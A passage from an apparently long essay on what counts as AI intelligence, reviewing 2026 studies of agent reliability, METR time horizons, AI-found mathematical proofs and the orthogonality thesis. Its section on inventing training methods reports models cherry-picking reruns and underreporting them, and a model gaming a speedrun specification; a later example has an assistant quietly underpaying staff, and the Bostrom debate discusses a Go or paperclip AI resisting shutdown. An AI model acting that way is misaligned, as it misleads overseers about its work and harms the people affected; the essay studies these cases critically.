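Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with an airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Where a model allowed it, the team also switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice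 of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured and offer fewer ways to go wrong.

The dimensions improved unevenly. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order,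 and the amount of computing they used on the same task varied widely.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem. But the consistency formula may explain part of the pattern. A weak model that never solves a hard task scores 1 for consistency on it, whereas a better model that solves it half the time scores 0. A model's score therefore falls when it begins to solve a task sometimes, and rises again only as it gets closer to solving it every time. The formula can't explain why models have trouble with reworded instructions, so the finding that reliability lags still holds, but the consistency scores probably exaggerate the lag. The study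 also predates GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, and it used only one harness for each benchmark.

Reliability needs separate measurements because two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in how far a company can trust them, like the two agents in the ten-task example. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would not need these measurements, since it would succeed every time and its complete confidence would be justified. No current model is close to that on realistic tasks, and researchers write harder benchmarks whenever models catch up.

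They also respond to the objection that consistency is sometimes unwelcome. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every day would be consistent but nearly useless, and a model that always follows the same path during training may never discover a better one. They answer that users can leave out whichever measures conflict with their purpose. That is sensible for choosing a tool, but a definition of intelligence that also requires novelty should require a system to succeed consistently without requiring it to produce the same output each time.

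### Long tasks and repeated attempts

On long tasks, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, small error rates add up, so reliability determines what a system can do at all. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A short test would hardly detect this difference, even though only the second agent would usually succeed at the long task.

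In practice, agents can repair some of their mistakes. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten errors does as well on the whole task as one that gets 99.9% right the first time.

Long tasks are a problem for the view that intelligence is a system's best performance. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. Its best performance would be flawless, but hardly anyone would say that it could do the task. With unlimited attempts, a random text generator would eventually print a proof of any provable theorem, and its best performance would match a great mathematician's. "Best performance" therefore has to mean the best within a reasonable number of attempts, which makes the success rate part of the definition.

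An agent's score depends heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds at a task on 70% of runs, the chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, while the chance of success on all five (pass^5) is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If the agent always solved the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always failed the other 30, both measures would be 70%. According to Princeton, the gap between the two kinds of measure was substantial for every model.

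### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, combines task length and success rate in one measure, the *time horizon*, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. These times describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

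Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a rough guess of about half a minute.

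At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore reflected gaps in what it could do as well as inconsistency.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, on which models still do worse than people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working-week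 figure refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually do, a 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, though on a different set of tasks.

Long horizons are hard to measure accurately. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discussed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved nearly every task in the set. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimated rather than measured.

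The results also depend on how analysts treat the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend looks much more reliable than any single horizon. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks appear shorter than they really are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

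METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. A smooth line on METR's chart can therefore hide uneven progress. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

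### From test tasks to office work

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined how well coding agents perform for its own staff. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

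A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The gap is at least as large at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' internal data to compare real work with estimates on METR's scale. According to Faisal, Naam's 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. However, Naam extrapolated those estimates from a separate index of AI capability, so they are not METR's measurements.

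The internal figures for OpenAI's agents in late 2026 look roughly like GPT-5's results on METR's tasks in 2025. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas an employee's request may depend on last month's meeting or an unwritten preference. METR had warned of this difference and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole.

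Some of the gap may arise because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, a possibility Naam lists among the objections to his argument. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, neither an agent nor a person could reach 80%. A fair comparison would require giving people the same requests and the same background information.

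### How checking produces reliability

A system can be reliable even if most of its attempts are wrong, provided something catches the errors. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a theorem on only 1% of its attempts, and a program checks each proof without error. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The checker rejects all the wrong proofs, so the system can fail only by returning nothing. A mathematician who has one great idea in ten years works much the same way if she tests her ideas in private and publishes only those that survive.

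An imperfect check helps much less on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, about 96% of the accepted answers will be correct, but if it is right 1% of the time, only about 9% will be.

Asking a model the same question several times can sometimes replace checking its answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, because if the model makes the same mistake on every run, the majority answer will be wrong too. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, which rules out most essays and research plans.

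People often check an AI system's output themselves. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a programmer reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for the person supervising it.

Human checking also takes time. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time and the employee redoes the failures, the employee spends an average of 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes per task. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone. Delegation saves time only when the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time to do the task, which is one third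 here.

Some work has no good check. A laboratory that chooses a research direction may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and will never learn what the alternatives would have produced. Other checks come too late, after an agent has already sent the money or deleted the files. Models are also harder to improve at work that lacks a good check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics by rewarding models for correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them.

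The reliability clause therefore makes most sense if it applies to what a system finally delivers, using a stated amount of time and money, and not to every attempt along the way. Failed proofs do no harm if the checker discards them, even if there are 499 for every correct one, whereas a payroll system that sends out wrong payslips at that rate is unreliable because it delivers its errors.

### Human error

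People would not pass a strict test of reliability either. Members of the public failed to finish ARC Prize's demonstration games in 58% of their attempts. They tried each game only once, so we can't tell from this figure who would always fail and who was having a bad day. Having the same person play a game five times wouldn't settle it, because people remember what they learned on earlier attempts. An agent can start each run with no memory of the last, so its consistency is easier to measure than a person's.

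METR's comparison also overstates human performance in one respect, because it sets the length of most tasks by averaging only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including the attempts where professionals gave up or got the answer wrong would raise the AI systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Much of people's reliability comes from checks by other people. A hospital might have a second pharmacist verify each prescription before it reaches a patient. If each pharmacist independently misses 1% of dangerous errors, one error in 10,000 gets past both. Neither pharmacist is that reliable alone, so it would be unfair to compare the hospital's record with that of a model working without a checker.

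## Whether current AI reliably produces new results

AI systems answered a series of long-standing mathematical questions in 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom list some of the early ones in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Nobody knew these answers before, so they are new even on the strictest reading of the proposed definition. The definition also requires reliability and breadth, and single successes are weak evidence of either.

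### An operator with no invariant subspace

When a globe turns, most of its points move, but the axis stays in place and the plane of the equator turns within itself. The axis and the plane are *invariant subspaces* of the rotation, because the rotation sends each into itself.

Hilbert space extends ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions. Each point is an infinite list of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. One operation on these lists moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. It sends any list that starts with zero to another list that starts with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every linear operation with a limit on how much it can stretch any list has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

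Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no invariant subspace in the 1970s and 1980s, but on spaces less regular than Hilbert space. In 2023 Enflo posted an argument that every operator on Hilbert space has one.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

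The model found an example that people had been unable to find, though they had supplied the question and the theory around it. NASA's engineers could calculate how well each candidate antenna would perform, but nobody can test an operation on infinitely many subspaces one at a time, so the model had to find a proof as well as an example. This is a strong case of invention, but it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

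### Which bits matter to a quantum computer

Quantum computers can find some repeating patterns in data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suggested that an advantage this large depends on such patterns. They conjectured that for yes-or-no questions about random data, an ordinary computer could nearly always match a quantum computer without exponentially more reads.

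Aaronson and Ambainis reduced the question to one about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. The *influence* of a bit measures how much that probability changes, on average, when the bit flips. They conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence. Earlier theorems allowed that influence to shrink exponentially as the degree grew. The conjecture is limited to low degrees because a high-degree polynomial can vary a great deal even when every bit has little influence. Majority vote is an example. If a million people vote at random in a two-way election, each vote decides the result only about once in 1,250 elections.

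If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one on most inputs. It reads the most influential bit, works out the simpler polynomial that remains, and repeats until the unread bits hardly affect the answer. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown this, so only the conjecture itself, a statement about polynomials, still needed a proof.

A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026, on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system used a non-public Anthropic model. The proof has a certificate from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through the proof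 and understood it.

After Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If someone formalised the invariant subspace problem and forgot to exclude the trivial cases, for example, a computer could prove in one line that the answer is yes, because every operation sends the whole space into itself.

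Other famous problems were solved in the same month. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the statement P ≠ NP, each with a Lean version. Luck is a less likely explanation when two companies reach the same result, though the second may have benefited from knowing that the problem could be solved.

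In August, OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems, including whether there are *non-sofic groups*, which are infinite systems of symmetries that finite ones can't approximate. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes a report that two older models then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. The older models evidently had the ability already, but needed someone to ask them the right question.

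### Two problems out of 68

Companies choose which results to announce, and Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that omit the number of attempts "a numerator without a denominator". According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many.

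One test used a list of problems fixed in advance, which gave a denominator for the success rate. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open. Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. This produced 68 statements in Lean. Five models each got one attempt per statement, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours, and no internet access or human help. To succeed, a model had to submit a proof or disproof that passed a Lean checker.

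GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other models solved none. The research group Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers whose selections all have different totals can't be much smaller than powers of two | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
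| 74 | A network can be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n numbers involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast the maximum number of links grows when some pattern is forbidden | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

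Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Powers of two give a largest number equal to 50% of 2ⁿ, and the second set lowers this to 44% for n = 4. Erdős thought the percentage could never fall below some fixed limit, and mathematicians had reached about 22%. Astra proved that with enough numbers the percentage can be as small as anyone likes.

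At $300 per attempt, the scored run would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. It actually cost about $37,000, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the testers' stand-in prices were too low. Each failed attempt cost between $545 and $572. The run also produced a disproof of problem 1 for $405, which the official score excludes because it went over budget. With that disproof included, the run cost about $12,000 per solution.

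Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. The successful attempts, including repeat solutions, cost a total of about $4,600, so roughly 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts. Still, $44,000 is less than many mathematicians earn in a year, and people had worked on most of these problems for decades.

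Astra's successes were concentrated on a few problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced nothing. Nobody knew beforehand which problems it would solve reliably. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. Astra was therefore reliable on these two problems without giving the same argument every time, as the proposed definition requires.

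The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because the test also requires it to translate its arguments into Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written version could cite. The problems are also an extremely hard standard for reliability, since nearly every professional mathematician would score zero on them in 72 hours.

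According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. The problems were chosen for their difficulty, and these 17 were solved in about three months. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. But nobody can calculate a success rate from this without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost.

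Choosing open problems also makes it much harder to mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in existing papers. Even a new solution may contain no big new idea, because a small change to a known method that everyone had missed can solve a famous problem. Adamczewski and Bloom think experts will need time to tell which of Astra's arguments contain important ideas. Boden, though, counts both exploring accepted methods and combining familiar ideas as creative.

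Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Astra comes closer to meeting the breadth requirement than EQP, the program that solved the Robbins problem, because Astra also plays unfamiliar games and drafts tax returns. But in every Erdős case, a person had already found the question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it.

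### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 125 days. The testers compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

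On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it slowed training, and after the testers accounted for this and removed improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. This can make even a useless technique look good, because results vary by chance. The best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

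Misleading results like these are worse for a research department than a clearly reported failure, because a researcher has to spend time finding out what really happened.

The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still fell short. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

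The comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage in one respect, because the human technique was a published success. Many human teams have presumably spent just as much computing time on ideas that failed. To compare success rates, the testers would need to include those failures or give several human teams the same assignment and budget. A single technique is also a very small sample.

Models did better on a task that could be scored more quickly. The AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to improve the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, so that a small language model reached a set standard in fewer steps. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026), Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and a record that dozens of people had built over months. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method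 in any of the runs, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Fable 5 therefore produced a desirable result that was new mainly in how it combined its parts.

A quick score can also encourage cheating. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a record for training an image classifier quickly, but also gamed the specification by exploiting the wording of the task.

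### Research that experts had to judge

Some research has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes rejected agent papers from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project in which the original researchers do the grading. The project's members recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they had expected the outcome.

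People who have worked on a question are well placed to notice a shallow answer to it, though they may also prefer their own approach. Two rejections show that agents can complete the engineering without producing acceptable research, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

One of METR's November tests asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires finding a good question as well as answering it. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

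However, METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Work can presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff. The models had therefore improved considerably on a task that needs human judges, but had not yet produced anything those judges wanted to use. It would help to know how many human-designed evaluations the same judges would accept, because researchers also discard many of one another's ideas.

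*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports more favourable results from testing AI on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. Fable 5.1 and Astra scored 65% on average on tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects, judged by the same standards as human work. This is better evidence of breadth than of invention, since much of an organisation's regular work needs to be competent but not new.

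### Faster, but without a spark?

Ben Goertzel's complaint to Musser fits these results. He said Astra is faster than he is, which lets him get more done, but that it lacks a creative spark.

In a pilot study, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 on making a training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that the people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

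Speed can still lead to new results if it lets researchers try more ideas. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

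Anthropic also says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This percentage counts every decision equally. If people make one decision in twenty, but that decision is which problem to work on, they may still supply most of the originality. Anthropic itself says that Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach.

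Goertzel's remark is good evidence about how Astra helps one experienced researcher, but as a general claim about the model it is hard to reconcile with problem 1, which no mathematician had solved in 95 years. He could reply that a creative spark means finding new questions and new kinds of explanation rather than answering old questions. That distinction is reasonable, but many gifted mathematicians are better at solving problems than at posing them.

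### Missing ability or missing feedback

AI therefore produces new results most dependably on *verifiable tasks*, where someone can check the result quickly and objectively. It does worse on *open-ended tasks*, such as choosing a research direction, which have no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

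Checks help a model during training, and afterwards they catch its mistakes. A model that designs research projects gets much less of this help at either stage. The gap might therefore reflect missing feedback, in which case models would improve once someone found a way to supply it. Or the models might lack an ability that feedback alone would not give them, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking.

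Models can succeed without an automatic checker during the attempt, which supports the missing-feedback explanation. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of the First Proof project, in which four AI systems attempted ten problems that mathematicians had solved but never published. Thirty expert referees judged the systems' proofs, written in ordinary language, for correctness, novelty and exposition. Proofs for seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. If models learned this skill largely from checkable problems in training, they can evidently use it where no program is checking them. The improvement in evaluation design also suggests that models are progressing on open-ended tasks, though more slowly.

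Past claims that AI lacked certain abilities have also become outdated. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) listed genuinely novel problems among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage. Part of its evidence was that leading systems scored under 5% on a set of unfamiliar grid puzzles in 2025. The paper appeared in July 2026, and by September Astra was playing unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people.

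The failed attempt to invent a training method counts against a simple version of the feedback explanation, because the agents could measure their results. But their feedback was slow and noisy, and it took a lot of computing. If each serious experiment takes 50 hours of computing, a budget of 3,000 hours allows only 60 experiments, and chance will distort some of the results. Lean can check far more attempts in that time, and chance doesn't affect its results. Scoring was also faster on the optimizer task, and Fable 5 did much better there, though without a fundamentally new method. That may show a lack of invention, or only that the score rewarded fewer steps rather than novelty.

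A better experiment would change only the feedback. Epoch AI could repeat its test, but run each of the agent's ideas many times at its own expense and report only the reliable average to the agent. If the agent then came close to the human technique, poor feedback had probably held it back. If it still got about 15% of the gain, the problem would more likely be its ideas or how it carried them out.

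The effect of training would need a separate experiment. Developers could train a model on experts' verdicts about research plans in subjects such as chemistry, economics and linguistics, then ask it for plans in geology. Geologists would judge these alongside plans from people given the same background information and time, without knowing which were which. If the model matched those people, it would have learned a general skill that it had previously lacked the feedback to acquire, whereas improvement only in the three practised subjects would mean it had learned what those particular judges prefer.

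Even a success would leave open whether the model learns efficiently. A scientist may choose only a dozen research directions in a career, and learn years later how each one turned out. If a model needs a hundred thousand graded plans to reach the same judgment, then on Chollet's account, needing that much feedback is a lack of intelligence. But scientists also learn from supervisors, referees and colleagues, who spend years telling them which ideas are dull, and a fair comparison would have to count that feedback too.

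## Whether outcomes must be desirable and whether self-harm is a failure of intelligence

The proposed definition requires outcomes to be desirable without specifying to whom. For example, a research plan that pleases a panel of geologists is desirable to those geologists.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to cut payroll costs, and the assistant starts rounding every shift down to the nearest quarter-hour. The company's 400 employees, who earn $20 an hour, each lose about seven minutes' pay per shift, which saves the company roughly $930 a day. The outcome is desirable to the user, who is the manager, but it is not desirable in itself if it is wrong to underpay people for their work. Whether it is desirable to the assistant depends on what the assistant was pursuing, which might have been a lower payroll total or a good rating from the manager.

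### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's definition and Yudkowsky's both judge an agent by its own goals or rewards, whatever they are. The best-known defence of this approach is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis* because intelligence and goals vary independently, like axes at right angles. For example, a brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

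Bostrom's thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would book an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning his schedule.

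Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

According to Bostrom's thesis, even a very intelligent agent would not necessarily discover what is good and then do it. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports this, but the thesis doesn't require Hume to be right. An agent might believe its goal was bad and have an even stronger desire to pursue it, or it might plan very well but lack whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp moral facts.

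Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence, which they call *instrumental*, but object to how the thesis is used in a common argument about AI risk. That argument holds that AI may come to surpass people in virtually every domain and escape their control, and that its goals could be disastrous because any goal can go with any level of intelligence. They reply that an AI that surpassed people in every domain would also surpass them at thinking about which goals are worth having. People regularly think about their goals in this way. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game, or stop playing to deal with something more important.

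Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program. People who worry about such machines say it would realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can think about the world beyond the board, they see no good reason why it would think only about how to win.

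The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the program could consider that idea but would have no reason to accept it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) uses as its main example a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal will nearly always result in more. It would change its goal only in unusual cases, such as if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and even then it would change for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is probably instrumental, though he leaves open whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of anyone's goals.

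This reply is convincing for a machine with one explicit goal, but less so for people, who have many vague, conflicting goals and often need intelligence to work out what they want. Häggström regards this as human confusion. But language models may be more like people than like the paperclip machine in this respect, because developers train them towards many aims at once and no line of code states a final goal.

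Some people want general intelligence to include the ability to reject a bad goal. The newsletter article *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence* (Geudens, 2026) proposes that a generally intelligent system should recognise when a goal is "incoherent, destructive, based on false premises or simply unworthy of pursuit". A good planner can discover that a goal is incoherent or rests on a mistake, since such a goal cannot be achieved or won't bring what its owner expects. But to call a goal unworthy, the system needs a standard of worth, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

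If Bostrom is right, a definition that requires outcomes to be good in themselves combines separate measurements of intelligence and goodness in one score. A machine that pursued a terrible goal brilliantly would score low on intelligence, and a government that relied on the score might overlook the machine. If Müller and Cannon are right, a generally intelligent system must be able to examine its goals, but its outcomes need not be good. Their argument doesn't assume that more intelligent beings automatically behave more ethically, and a person can think carefully about fraud and then commit it. Neither position therefore supports requiring outcomes to be desirable.

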